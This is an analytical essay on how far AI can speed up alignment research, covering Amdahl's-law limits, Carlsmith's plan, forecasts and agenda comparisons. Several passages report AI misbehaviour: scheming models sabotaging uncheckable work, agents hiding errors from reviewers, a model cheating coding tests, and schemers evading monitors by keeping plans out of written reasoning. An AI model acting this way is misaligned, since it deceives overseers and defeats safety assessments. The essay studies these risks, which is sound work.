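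*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), a LessWrong post, objected that such speedups require AI to accelerate nearly every detail of the work. The forecasters answered with an example in which implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, but AI chooses experiments far better than people do. Research could still go more than twice as fast, because researchers would learn more from each experiment. The post's author replied that research involves many different activities, and that AI would probably learn to implement experiments before it learned to choose them well. In alignment research today, AI speeds up implementing experiments more than choosing them, the reverse of the forecasters' example.

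One commenter then applied Amdahl's law to people instead of AI. If people are very slow at one crucial task, an AI that is good at it could finish the whole project far sooner than they would. Suppose 199 tasks take people a year each and one takes them 100 years, all done in parallel. An AI that is half as fast at some of the 199 but a hundred times faster at the long one would finish in two years instead of 100. The post's author replied that AI research has no such long serial task and asked which one the commenter had in mind, but nobody in the thread named one.

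That is a good reply to the commenter, but a slow share can also consist of many small tasks. The author's example has 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gives almost no help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays slow, and the ceiling on the overall speedup is at most 100 times. Someone pointed out in reply that AI researchers only as good as people at those ten activities, but thirty times faster, would raise the ceiling to 3,000 times.

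The argument ended mostly because of a definition. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* accepts Greenblatt's point that the forecast defines its milestones by the weakest relevant skill. A "superhuman AI researcher" has to beat people at whatever would otherwise hold research back. By that definition, Amdahl's law can't limit what happens after the milestone, so the author withdraws that part of the objection. The author still finds the largest speedups hard to believe and would like to see a full list of the activities involved in producing a model.

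This settles little about AI systems that have not reached the milestone, and it concerns speedups so large that 1% of the work matters. In the five-task example, the three slow tasks made up half of the work and went only 1.2 to 2 times faster. That limits the overall speedup to about 3 times, even without a hidden 1% of the work.

The author first argued that many fast agents might not be worth much if they choose experiments badly, but conceded in an added note that speed and scale can improve quality by generating many outputs and testing them, "if you have a good way of identifying the best output". This smaller concession is the most useful part of the exchange for alignment.

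### Searching for a training fix

Suppose a team wants to stop a model from falsely claiming that it has finished coding tasks, and the team already has a benchmark it trusts. Building the benchmark took 20 days, and finding a training method by hand would take another 60. If agents can find the method in two days, the total falls from 80 days to 22, a speedup of about 3.6. The speedup would be 4 if the search took no time at all.

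The team can then use the same benchmark on its next four models, so it does the slow work only once. By hand, the benchmark and five searches would take 320 days. With agents they take 30, so the speedup is almost 11.

Brute force plausibly works in this case, as it did in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment. Each attempt takes half an hour of training, so a bad idea wastes little time. Agents can make many attempts at once, and the next attempt doesn't require years of thought. The main risk is that a high score doesn't carry over to the model the team cares about, as happened in the weak-to-strong experiment. The team would need to test the winning method on that model and keep checking that the benchmark still suits each new model.

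### Deciding whether the benchmark measures deception

Now suppose the team wants to know whether a low rate of false claims means the model is not deceptive. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and this is an example of why. Agents could write a thousand alternative benchmarks in a day, but to pick the best one, the team would need to know which models are deceptive, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure.

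Letting a hundred agents vote wouldn't help much either, because copies of one model may all make the same mistakes about what deception looks like.

More searching can also add to the slow work. The harder agents search for a method that scores well, the more likely they are to find one that teaches the model to deceive in ways the benchmark doesn't cover. The team then has to think harder about what the score means than it would have after five careful attempts.

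The team could still learn something by training a hundred models to deceive in different ways and seeing how many the benchmark catches. Agents could do most of this in parallel, and it would expose a clearly bad benchmark, such as one that missed half of the models. But a benchmark that caught all of them might still miss a model that had learned to deceive without anyone training it to. Someone has to judge how similar such a model would be to the hundred, even if the team trains a thousand more of the same kind.

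## Will the slow tasks be automated soon after the fast ones?

A low ceiling does little harm if it lasts only a few weeks. In the five-task example, the project went 2.9 times faster. If AI later made its three slow tasks (formulating problems, choosing directions and interpreting results) ten times faster than they were without AI, the project would go 12.5 times faster. How much a team gets done in a critical year then depends mostly on when the change comes:

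| When the slow tasks speed up | Work done in 12 months, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Never | 2.9 |
| After 9 months | 5.3 |
| After 6 months | 7.7 |
| After 3 months | 10.1 |

### Carlsmith's two-step argument

Carlsmith makes the fullest argument that the slow tasks could follow the fast ones. His goal of matching top human experts includes conceptual research, and he proposes to get there in two steps:

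1. Automate the alignment research that people can check with experiments or formal methods.
2. Do a huge amount of that research to find out when people can trust AI systems with conceptual work, and to make the systems more trustworthy at it.

He is optimistic about the first step partly because developers are automating machine-learning experiments anyway. Alignment experiments also often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments, though he notes this would change if researchers had to compare methods of pre-training, the large first stage of a model's training.

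Many conceptual claims can't be tested, but researchers can test a method for judging such claims by trying it on questions whose answers they already know. One family of methods is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people evaluate the work of AI. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists who don't know string theory can use the model to reproduce them. They could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether a method helps people find the ones they had missed. They could also train a model only on data up to a certain date and score its forecasts of later events.

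People can also judge the process that produced a piece of research instead of the research itself. Researchers would study how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't. For example, they could train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones they can still check, and use the results as evidence about problems too hard to check. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might add evidence about whether the model is really trying to do the task. All of this is experimental work, so researchers could do far more of it once AI has automated experiments.

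The plan looks circular, because building a trustworthy AI researcher may itself take conceptual research. Carlsmith replies that developers don't necessarily need to do much physics to build an AI that can do physics. He is cautiously optimistic that the conceptual work needed at this stage is small enough for people to do most of it, but he accepts that there could be more. He adds that conceptual research might be *easier* to automate because feedback on it doesn't have to wait for an experiment to finish.

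The argument is weakest where it extrapolates from easier problems to the hardest ones. One reader of the essay pointed out that a model trained on people's judgements of research might learn what looks good to people instead of what is good. The two could match on easy and moderately hard problems but differ on the hardest ones, where nobody could see the difference. The string theory experiment avoids much of this problem because the results exist independently of what the reviewers think. No such results exist for most of the large questions in philosophy, or for whether a far more capable model would be safe. Carlsmith admits that the experiments are harder to run in these areas, and suggests starting with narrower questions on which philosophers agree.

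Carlsmith's argument also assumes that the models aren't scheming, or covertly working against the people who test them. A scheming model could behave well on every problem people can check and sabotage the rest. He therefore treats detecting and preventing scheming as an especially important part of the experimental work.

### Whether developers will solve the problem anyway

Evaluation is a problem for AI developers too, and Carlsmith takes some comfort from this. A company that wants AI to design products, plan a business or cure cancer also has to tell good work from bad. If poor evaluation slows profitable automation, companies will spend a lot on improving evaluation, and alignment researchers can use what they find.

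A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay argued that ordinary science depends more on conceptual thinking than Carlsmith allowed. The reader had looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found two answers, about one millisecond and about ten. The reader said the shorter time measured how quickly the chemical drifts out of the gap between nerve cells. Repeating both measurements would have confirmed both numbers, so someone had to consider that one of them might measure the wrong thing.

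Carlsmith answered that scientists could probably test such an idea once an AI had suggested it, so it would not count as conceptual research in his sense. He agreed that science needs a lot of conceptual *thinking*, and that market pressure will therefore push developers to make AI good at it.

The reader next objected that a researcher can usually check an idea that an AI says is missing from a paper, but can't check that nothing is missing when the AI says the paper looks fine. Carlsmith saw no clear reason why this would be worse in alignment than in capabilities research, where developers might ask an AI to suggest a better model design. Another participant proposed a lower standard, requiring the AI only to be about as good as human researchers at raising important considerations. That seems right for everyday research, but it is less reassuring for an overall safety assessment, because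 a single missing consideration can make the assessment wrong.

Another commenter disputed the incentive itself. Suppose an owner gives an AI $100,000 and promises to reward it if the account later holds $1 billion, after a year of checks for anything illegal. The owner never has to judge whether the AI's decisions along the way were good, only whether the money is there. If developers can train AI this way, they can automate much of the economy without learning to evaluate work that is hard to judge. The essay's answer is that such rewards are slow and rare, so they are hard to train on. The commenter didn't accept this, because people manage long projects that nobody trained them for.

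Each side has a point, and they are partly discussing different work. Commercial pressure will probably make AI better at the kind of thinking used to solve the neurotransmitter puzzle, which would help with interpreting a single alignment experiment. It gives developers less reason to improve AI on questions whose answers never affect sales or experimental results. But Carlsmith himself worries that companies might automate capabilities research long before the other sciences, in which case the better methods would arrive after much of the critical period had passed.

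### Africa's forecasts

Few people have forecast when alignment research tasks will be automated. Africa did so on 14 March 2026, and some of his forecasts can now be compared with what has happened.

He expected AI to automate specified technical execution almost fully, for most tasks relevant to alignment, within 6 to 12 months, or between September 2026 and March 2027. He thought well-specified mathematical and theoretical work might take another 6 to 12 months. Formalization is close to what the list of five tasks calls formulating problems. He expected AI to help with it as a brainstorming partner, giving "something like 2x", with no sudden jump within 18 months. In a typical session, an AI would produce 20 possible definitions of a problem and a person would decide which one captured the real worry. His team had said that it hadn't yet found the right precise questions for three of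 its five agendas, so he regarded formalization as the main bottleneck. He also expected research taste to stay mostly human for those 18 months.

The execution forecast looks roughly right, but how right depends on what counts as automated. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues concluded from public evidence that AI companies are close to fully handing off the execution of AI research. At Anthropic, Claude does at least large chunks of the task in more than 90% of the work, although people still direct it closely and put the pieces together. The share that Claude "leads", doing most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise and approve, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic reports that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured. OpenAI's agents still couldn't finish most four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. AI has taken over most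 of the execution, as Africa expected, but people are still needed far more often than "near-fully automated" suggests. His deadline is still three months away, and these figures cover AI research in general.

Africa based part of his forecast on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. He started from 14.5 hours, which he thought was probably an overestimate, and projected three cases:

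| Assumed doubling time | Task length by October 2026 | By April 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 months | 1.25 days | 2.5 days |
| 129 days | 2 days | 4–5 days |
| About 90 days | 4 days | 15–18 days |

These seem to be 24-hour days, so two of them would be more than a working week. Pistillo and colleagues put the recent doubling time at about four months, which is close to the middle case. But Africa had already noted in March that models were close to the limit of METR's tasks, so it is hard to say what the true length was by October. The length is much shorter in real research, where OpenAI's agents completed just under half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help that month. OpenAI's tasks are probably messier than METR's, but the difference is a good reason not to read "two days" as two days of ordinary research.

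His expectation that theory would lag now looks doubtful for problems that are already stated precisely. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a machine-verified solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 10,000 coordinated agents worked on it for 88 hours. Machine-checking a proof is among the most reliable forms of evaluation, so the result is encouraging for the first step of Carlsmith's plan. However, it is only weak evidence about formalization, because mathematicians had stated the problem long before.

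It is too early to judge the forecast for formalization, which runs until September 2027, and nobody seems to have measured the gain. The limited evidence fits the forecast, since people still choose the research directions. Even in an Anthropic project that Pistillo and colleagues describe, where agents designed every experiment, people set the direction. One person whose opinion Africa recorded suggested that by the end of 2026 people might be no better than an AI at judging what to pursue. Africa called this highly speculative, and no public evidence supports it so far. But the share of work that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so the lack of change so far is weak evidence about next year.

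Africa also thought that some developments could upset his forecasts with little warning. The most important would be a breakthrough in checking claims about alignment, such as a tool that quickly turned a proposed definition into predictions an experiment could test. Formalization would then become ordinary technical work with fast feedback. Training on many checkable tasks might also suddenly produce good general judgement. He suggested that taste, which people experience as intuition, might be something a model can search for. He also mentioned AI that works directly with images, speech and interactive tools, for instance by exploring a model's training visually. This would mostly speed up open-ended technical work.

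None of these has clearly happened, but Carlsmith's second step aims to produce the breakthrough in checking. If that step works, Africa's forecast for formalization will probably be too pessimistic.

### Handing over the slow tasks

A company can let agents do the slow tasks before they are good at them, and it will be strongly tempted to, because this removes the delay. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time "idly waiting for human input". Without that wait, a single session could finish five times sooner. The gain for the whole company would be smaller, since other sessions can run while one waits. Pistillo and colleagues also say that AI companies expect that between 2027 and 2028 they will have AI build its own successors without any human direction, work, review or authorization. That forecast is about when companies will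 hand over the work, which could come well before AI does all of it reliably.

Carlsmith also suggests a middle way, in which an automated research process could keep running while people evaluate its output and step in only when they find a problem. This would keep people involved without holding up the research, but its safety would depend on whether they notice the problems.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the slow tasks may not be automated soon after the fast ones, even if no AI is scheming. They say the overall safety assessment of each new agent has to estimate how likely the agent is to be scheming. If the agent will also do alignment research, the assessment must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next generation of agents. The company will go ahead only if the estimated risk is low, and it will be right to do so only if the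 estimate is also accurate.

If the research fails to find a way to align the next agent, the company knows this and can stop, but if nobody notices a serious error in the research, the company may deploy a misaligned agent believing it is safe. In terms of Amdahl's law, the slow tasks would appear to have sped up even though the work that made them slow had not been done properly.

### How errors get past reviewers

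An agent trained on human approval learns its trainers' mistakes, and reviewers with the same blind spots then miss them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models already produce convincing but false proofs and oversell incomplete work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. Reviewers can now catch many such errors fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors to become harder to catch as agents take on work that is more difficult to check.

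Training for human approval also changes which errors remain. Suppose that out of every 100 papers an agent writes, ten contain an obvious error and ten contain a subtle one. Reviewers catch all of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, so they catch half of the total. The company then trains the agent on the reviewers' verdicts until it stops making obvious errors. The ten subtle errors remain, and reviewers catch none of them. A research director who remembers that reviewers used to catch half of the errors might wrongly conclude that the papers no longer contain any.

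In this version, training halves the number of bad papers and as many errors get past the reviewers as before, but a clean review now means much less. Training makes things worse if the agent also learns to hide errors instead of fixing them. An experiment that didn't work may be hard to repair and easy to describe in a flattering way, and the reviewer approves the paper in either case. If the agent learned to disguise four of the ten obvious errors, 14 bad papers would get through instead of ten. The most important unknown is therefore how often training teaches an agent to hide errors, which Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate.

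They give other reasons why reviewers may miss more errors in AI research than in human research:

- Agents can make mistakes that no person would make. A model can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a research agent could reveal that a situation is a test through its writing style alone, which a reviewer would be unlikely to check.
- Agents produce far more research, which puts reviewers under pressure to work quickly.
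- Agents may eventually design the measures that other agents optimise. A flaw in one measure then affects every result that relies on it.
- A solution for very capable AI may rest on arguments that people can't follow at all.

Science has progressed even though human researchers also make undetected errors. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this to repetition, since later work usually exposes earlier mistakes. This works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. Bowkis and colleagues don't think alignment can rely on repetition, because a company might deploy a misaligned AI before anyone found the mistake in its assessment. Their argument is most convincing for the final decision to deploy a very capable system. Before then, researchers can still find many errors by repeating experiments on weaker models.

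### Five tests that share one flaw

An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is right. Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and runs five tests on it. Each test catches a scheming model 80% of the time, and a model that isn't scheming always passes. The new model passes all five.

If the tests are independent, a scheming model would pass all five with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. The chance that the model is scheming is then

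$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2^5}{0.2 \times 0.2^5 + 0.8} \approx 0.00008$$

or about 1 in 12,500.

Now suppose that all five tests work by reading the model's written reasoning. There is a 10% chance that a scheming model would keep its plans out of that reasoning, in which case it would pass every test. Otherwise, each test catches it about 89% of the time. Each test on its own still catches a scheming model 80% of the time, exactly as before. But the probability that a scheming model passes all five is now about 0.1, so the chance that this model is scheming is

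$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 0.024$$

or about 1 in 41. A team that wrongly treated the tests as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 300.

| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if the tests are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.008% | 2.4% |
| 50 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

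Agents could run the other 45 tests in a day, but those tests would add almost nothing. One more test that also caught 80% of scheming models, but didn't depend on written reasoning, would reduce the risk to about 0.5%. So a lot of automated research can make an assessment look much stronger without making it much more reliable.

The example is easy because it states the flaw and how likely it is. Bowkis and colleagues write that in practice some connections between papers are obvious, such as a shared technique, and others are unknown. Papers may share a flaw because the agents that wrote them share weights and training data, because the reviewers share biases, or because the whole field shares an assumption. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at the same time.

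One way to simplify the problem is to base the assessment on a few key papers, but then somebody has to trust the agent that picked them. Another is to map which pieces of evidence depend on which, as some safety engineers do. This helps with the connections people know about.

How serious the problem is depends largely on whether an assessment can draw on truly independent evidence. Africa reports that Carlsmith thinks it might, using several separate lines of evidence, each of which people could check reasonably well. If so, people could assemble the assessment from ordinary technical results and might not need much of the judgement that Africa expects AI to automate last. Some people he heard from suspect that this works only if aligning very capable AI never requires an argument that humans can't understand, and nobody has yet shown which view is right.

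### Two remedies and what they lack

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to learn to do the hard-to-supervise tasks well, but can't learn this from human approval. The two remedies they consider, generalisation and scalable oversight, are also the main tools in the second step of Carlsmith's plan.

Generalisation means training an agent on a related task that people can check and relying on the skill to carry over. Suppose the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Developers could train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and score its predictions automatically. To predict well, the agent might have to learn what drives a model's behaviour. On the TasteVal benchmark, models already predict the results of AI experiments fairly well, so the training task is realistic.

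However, the agent learns only what those tests measure. If the honesty tests miss some kind of deception, an agent that predicts their results perfectly may miss it too. Developers also can't confirm that the skill has carried over to the real task without a better way to evaluate that task or a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the result.

Scalable oversight tries to provide that better evaluation, often by breaking a hard judgement into easier ones. In debate, for example, the judge may only have to decide the single point that the disagreement depends on. But some of the smaller questions may still be hard. A judge might have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about a much larger one, and experts could reasonably disagree. Bowkis and colleagues accept that the method would still be useful if each smaller question were easier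 than the original, but they consider it an open question whether this is true of alignment research.

Their other objection is that existing methods have no good way to combine the answers when they depend on one another. Debate breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument, where the conclusion follows if every step is right, but a safety assessment combines probabilities. In the example with five tests, a reviewer could correctly conclude that each test catches 80% of scheming models and still report a risk of 1 in 12,500 instead of 1 in 41. Checking the five answers more carefully wouldn't reveal the mistake, because all five are correct. The reviewer would have to judge what the tests have in common, which is also hard to supervise.

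## Which alignment agendas are most and least exposed?

Some alignment agendas need much less of this hard-to-supervise judgement than others. An agenda is a line of research with its own problem and methods, such as interpretability or scalable oversight. It is exposed to a low ceiling on its speedup if the tasks that AI speeds up least take up much of its researchers' time and it can't produce much of value without those tasks.

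### A scoring model from January 2026

The most detailed comparison comes from a forecaster who posted a scoring model online in January 2026, after about a week's work. The model covers five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, and tries to predict the order in which AI will make them ten times faster. The forecaster scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher score means that AI should find the area easier to speed up:

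- Task length: how short the area's smallest self-contained tasks are.
- Engineering: how much of the work is engineering or routine, as opposed to new insight.
- Data: how many papers and how much open code exist to train AI systems on.
- Feedback: how easily people can tell success from failure.
- Computing: how little progress depends on computing power, as opposed to researchers' labour.
- Scheming: how unlikely a scheming AI would be to sabotage the work.
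- Incentive: how much AI companies want to automate the area.

The forecaster chose scores after skimming papers and reading AI-written reports about the daily work in each area. For the data factor, the forecaster also counted papers on Google Scholar. For the engineering factor, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated ten papers per area. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT then scored everything themselves. The final average gives the forecaster's scores a weight of five eighths and splits the rest among the three chatbots.

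The table shows the results for the five safety areas. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon. AI control means preventing AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. The last two rows were recalculated from the published scores.

| Factor | Weight | Dangerous capability evaluations | AI control | Interpretability | Scalable oversight | Alignment theory |
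|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | 1.0 | 7.62 | 6.25 | 7.62 | 4.00 | 2.12 |
| Engineering | 1.5 | 7.56 | 6.06 | 4.56 | 5.00 | 1.50 |
| Data | 0.2 | 4.12 | 2.00 | 4.88 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| Feedback | 2.5 | 3.62 | 4.38 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 1.38 |
| Computing | 2.5 | 7.62 | 8.12 | 7.88 | 6.75 | 10.00 |
| Scheming | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Incentive | 0.5 | 5.38 | 4.62 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 1.88 |
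| Published weighted average | | 5.93 | 5.78 | 5.53 | 4.76 | 4.04 |
| Without the computing factor | | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Weighted harmonic mean | | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

A weighted average lets a high score on one factor make up for a low score on another, but under Amdahl's law the slow parts of a process limit its overall speedup, however fast the rest become. Alignment theory scores 10 on computing because it needs almost none, and that score supplies 72% of its weighted total. But needing little computing doesn't help theorists much if they can't tell whether an idea is right. Without the computing factor, alignment theory's score falls from 4.04 to 1.6, while the score for dangerous capability evaluations falls only from 5.93 to 5.2.

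The forecaster had reason to include computing, because an area that needs huge training runs will speed up less. The recalculation shows only that alignment theory owes its score to the absence of this one obstacle.

Amdahl's formula for several tasks is a weighted harmonic mean of their speedups, and low values pull a harmonic mean down a lot. Combining the scores this way puts interpretability first, though this is a rough check at best, because the factors aren't tasks and the scores aren't speedups. The order of the top three areas changes across the three ways of combining the scores, but alignment theory always comes last.

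The forecaster admits that the conclusions are sensitive to the weights. The model also leaves out human bottlenecks, partial automation, how easily researchers can divide the work, and whether they move between areas. These factors largely determine the maximum speedup, so the scores are a better guide to how much of an area AI can speed up than to where the area will get stuck.

Marius Hobbhahn's *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) separates pipeline automation, in which AI carries out a procedure that people designed, from research automation, in which AI also comes up with the ideas. Hobbhahn, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought AI could already automate many pipelines but was much more sceptical about research automation. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, ranks ten fields by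 how soon AI could run the whole research process with few or no people. The post, written by someone moving into technical AI safety, scores each field out of five for feedback quality and for economic incentive, and describes the ranking as rough.

### Training fixes

This agenda looks for ways to train a known bad behaviour out of a model and tests them on benchmarks. Coding and running experiments probably used to take most of the time. Agents can now do nearly all of that work, as they did in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, so most of the remaining human effort goes into formulating the problem, which here means building the benchmarks.

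Good benchmarks take a lot of work because so much depends on them. Hobbhahn expects researchers to face thousands of proposals from AI systems, with little time to understand any of them before choosing. A metric then has to separate real progress from overfitting, even if the AI is deliberately trying to game it.

Interpreting a better score is likely to be the slowest task when a model could hide the failure. Interpretation also gets harder when nobody can list in advance what might go wrong. In the May ranking, work on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, scores 4 out of 5 for feedback because the researchers know which flaw they put in. Emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely, scores 3 because there are so many kinds of behaviour to measure.

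Training fixes for well-understood failures can be useful even if these questions stay open. A model improves if it flatters its users less, even if nobody knows what that implies about its honesty in general. This agenda is therefore the least exposed of those compared here.

### Evaluations

Most of the work in evaluations is probably coding and running experiments, especially building the environments in which models take the tests. AI is already good at this. Hobbhahn notes that Anthropic used language models to write large sets of simple test questions in 2022, and that the rest of the field now does the same. In the next steps he describes, agents build complex environments, then improve perhaps a million of them around the clock while people decide which threats to test for. Agents take over the threat modelling only in his last step.

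He thinks building evaluations is a narrower skill than AI research in general, so AI might master it at least one model generation earlier. A weaker AI can write scenarios that reveal whether a stronger one tends to lie. Testing the stronger model's abilities is harder, although a weaker AI may still be able to set problems it can't solve if a program can check the answers.

Deciding what to test, and what a pass means, is much slower to automate than building the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous capability evaluation takes 5 days to formulate, 30 to build and 5 to interpret. If AI makes the building 20 times faster, the total falls from 40 days to 11.5, a speedup of about 3.5. An evaluation of whether a model is deceptive might need the same 30 days of building, but 15 days to formulate and 15 to interpret. The same AI help would cut the total from 60 days to 31.5,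 a speedup of only 1.9. Deception results are harder to interpret because an honest answer in a test might have several explanations, whereas a model either solves a dangerous problem or it doesn't.

This also explains most of the disagreement between the rankings. Evaluations rank first among the safety areas in the January forecaster and sixth out of ten in the May ranking. But the forecaster scored only dangerous capability evaluations, while the May ranking covers all kinds, with a note that capability evaluations will be easier to validate than alignment ones. Evaluations score low on feedback in both, with 3.62 out of 10 in the forecaster and 2 out of 5 in the May ranking. High scores for short tasks and engineering make up for this in the forecaster, but Amdahl's law rules out that kind of compensation.

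Evaluations that find a problem can be useful without the slowest work. If a model explains how to make a nerve agent, its developer can act on that immediately. A result that shows no problem is much less useful until someone has considered whether the test could have missed anything, or whether the model recognized that it was being tested. Hobbhahn therefore wants researchers to develop ways to measure that recognition before they run alignment evaluations.

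### Interpretability

Interpretability is hard to place because some of its work is very easy to automate and some is very hard. Hobbhahn thinks AI can take over repetitive steps such as labelling features (patterns of internal activity that seem to stand for something) and could soon try many small variations on a known method. He expects entirely new approaches to be very hard to automate, partly because researchers have struggled for about five years to agree on how to evaluate them.

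*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the evaluation problem. The experiment used six published analyses of circuits, which are groups of components in a model that together carry out a task. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 received the list of components and had to work out what each one does. It could, for example, replace a component's output with its output on a different prompt and see how the model's answer changed. It made about 14 such tool calls per component.

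The agent's explanations matched the published ones fairly well, though not consistently. But the published explanations were a poor standard for judging the agent. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word or word fragment, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples, it attended most to that word or fragment in only 42% of them. Claude also seemed to remember the published answer for at least one task. The agent could therefore score low by improving on the experts' explanations or score high by remembering them. A simpler system, which saw a fixed set of results and ran no experiments, did about as well as the agent.

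So human effort is moving towards interpreting results, and particularly towards checking interpretations made by other people and by agents. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the field "a dream problem for research agents", because the experiments run on computers and can test what causes what. He also says the bottleneck shifted in 2025 from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them.

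*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) measured how long that review takes. The study examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility problem, and 80% had at least one inconsistency or similar fault in coherence. (These rates are high partly because the automated reviewer checked everything three times and counted a problem if any check failed.) Human reviewers needed an average of 2.2 hours per piece. If agents produced 100 pieces a day, one person would need more than 27 eight-hour days to review a single day's output.

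AI can also do much of this reviewing. The automated reviewer found 67 of the 87 failures that people had found, plus 51 that they had missed. It needed to run the code to do this, and versions that could not run code agreed with the human reviewers only about 45% of the time. But the reviewer follows a checklist, which covers whether the code runs and whether a finding holds for another model, among other things, and does not cover whether the explanation is worth having. The comparison is also small, because the human reviewers were three of the paper's authors and only one person reviewed each piece.

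### Scoring interpretability by its usefulness

A different way around the problem is to stop asking whether an explanation is right and ask whether it helps. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* proposes a scoring method that needs no human judge:

1. Researchers collect perhaps 25 tasks whose answers are expensive to predict by watching a model from outside but possible to check automatically. One is to predict which new training example would improve the model most.
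2. An AI agent sees some of these tasks and develops a method for analysing the model's internals.
3. A second agent attempts the remaining tasks, once with the method and once without it.
4. The first agent's reward depends on how much the method helped.

For n held-out tasks, the reward is

$$\text{reward} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} R_t(\text{accuracy gained},\ \text{computing saved})$$

where R is a rule for each task that turns the two gains into one number. Because the first agent never sees the held-out tasks, it can't succeed with a trick that works on only one of them.

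If this works, improving interpretability methods becomes a matter of raising a measurable score. The post predicts with 66% confidence that AI will be able to do even open-ended interpretability research between 2027 and 2030, assuming that such research needs AI capable of tasks lasting 40 to 1,000 hours. It gives a 5% chance that the research produces a complete, readable account of the model, and a 35% chance that it produces a partial account that explains most of the model's performance. It gives a 25% chance to a collection of separate tools that don't add up to any general insight, and a 15% chance that methods which never look inside the model do best on every task.

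Even the 35% case might leave out what matters most for safety. If a scheming model's goal spans ten times more text than any training task, there is, according to the post, no clear reason why a method that scored well on those tasks would find the goal. Researchers could use an AI judge to score the search for scheming directly, but a hard enough search would learn the judge's biases.

Some interpretability researchers have moved in this direction anyway. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* urges colleagues to measure progress by results on proxy tasks. One popular test is the auditing game, in which an agent looks for a hidden behaviour trained into a model. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 such models. It found that tools that did well on their own often failed to help the agent, which did best with tools that only question the model from outside. The survey *Understanding AI from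 the Inside* (2026) likewise reports no clear gains from one newer tool for reading a model's internal activity. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that tools that succeed on implanted behaviours might not work on behaviours that arise naturally.

These tests make interpretability less exposed than it was, because agents can use them to improve tools without a person judging every explanation. The slowest remaining task is formulating problems, including deciding what would count as a good explanation in a new approach. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found a similar limit in two case studies from general AI research. The agents did the engineering unaided and proposed first hypotheses that experts found interesting, but they struggled to come up with new ideas when experiments disproved those hypotheses.

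This probably also explains why the May ranking gives interpretability 5 out of 5 for feedback, while the January forecaster gives it only 3.88 out of 10. The May author was thinking mainly of methods such as steering, which changes a model's internal activity and can be judged by what the model does next. The same author expects novel methods to need human insight. Interpretability can produce useful tools without that insight, but it is much less clear whether it can show that a model isn't scheming.

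### Scalable oversight

The rankings differ most on scalable oversight. The May ranking puts it first of ten, while the January forecaster puts it fourth of five. Hobbhahn says that progress there depends mostly on concepts, and that automating pipelines would therefore make little difference for now.

The May author scores interpretability 9 out of 10 and scalable oversight 8, but ranks scalable oversight first, expecting companies to put enormous effort into it because automating the other fields depends on it. The author concedes that this reasoning may be circular, since automating oversight research may itself require good oversight. The January forecaster gives scalable oversight only 4 out of 10 for incentive, and incentive makes up just 6% of the total weight.

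The May author is probably closer to the truth about incentives, given the commercial pressure to get better at evaluating AI's work. But Hobbhahn's point is about the conceptual part, which that pressure doesn't make easier.

Formulating problems appears to take most of the human effort here and to be the slowest task to automate. Africa reports that Google DeepMind's debate researchers ran into problems that were hard to foresee, such as juries whose members' verdicts were too correlated. Agents can test fifty ways of making jurors more independent, but first somebody has to notice that the jurors all make the same mistakes and see that this undermines the method, which is a different kind of work from testing fixes.

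Experiments in this agenda can also be slow, because they often test whether a method helps people judge better, as in Carlsmith's proposed string theory test. If such a trial needs 100 participants for two hours each, faster agents don't shorten those two hours. Researchers could replace the participants with AI models, but they would then be measuring how well the method helps AI models rather than people.

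Without new concepts, the agenda can still improve existing methods on questions with known answers. Better reviewing would help every other agenda. It would not solve the problem of combining dependent evidence, because nobody yet has a good method to improve.
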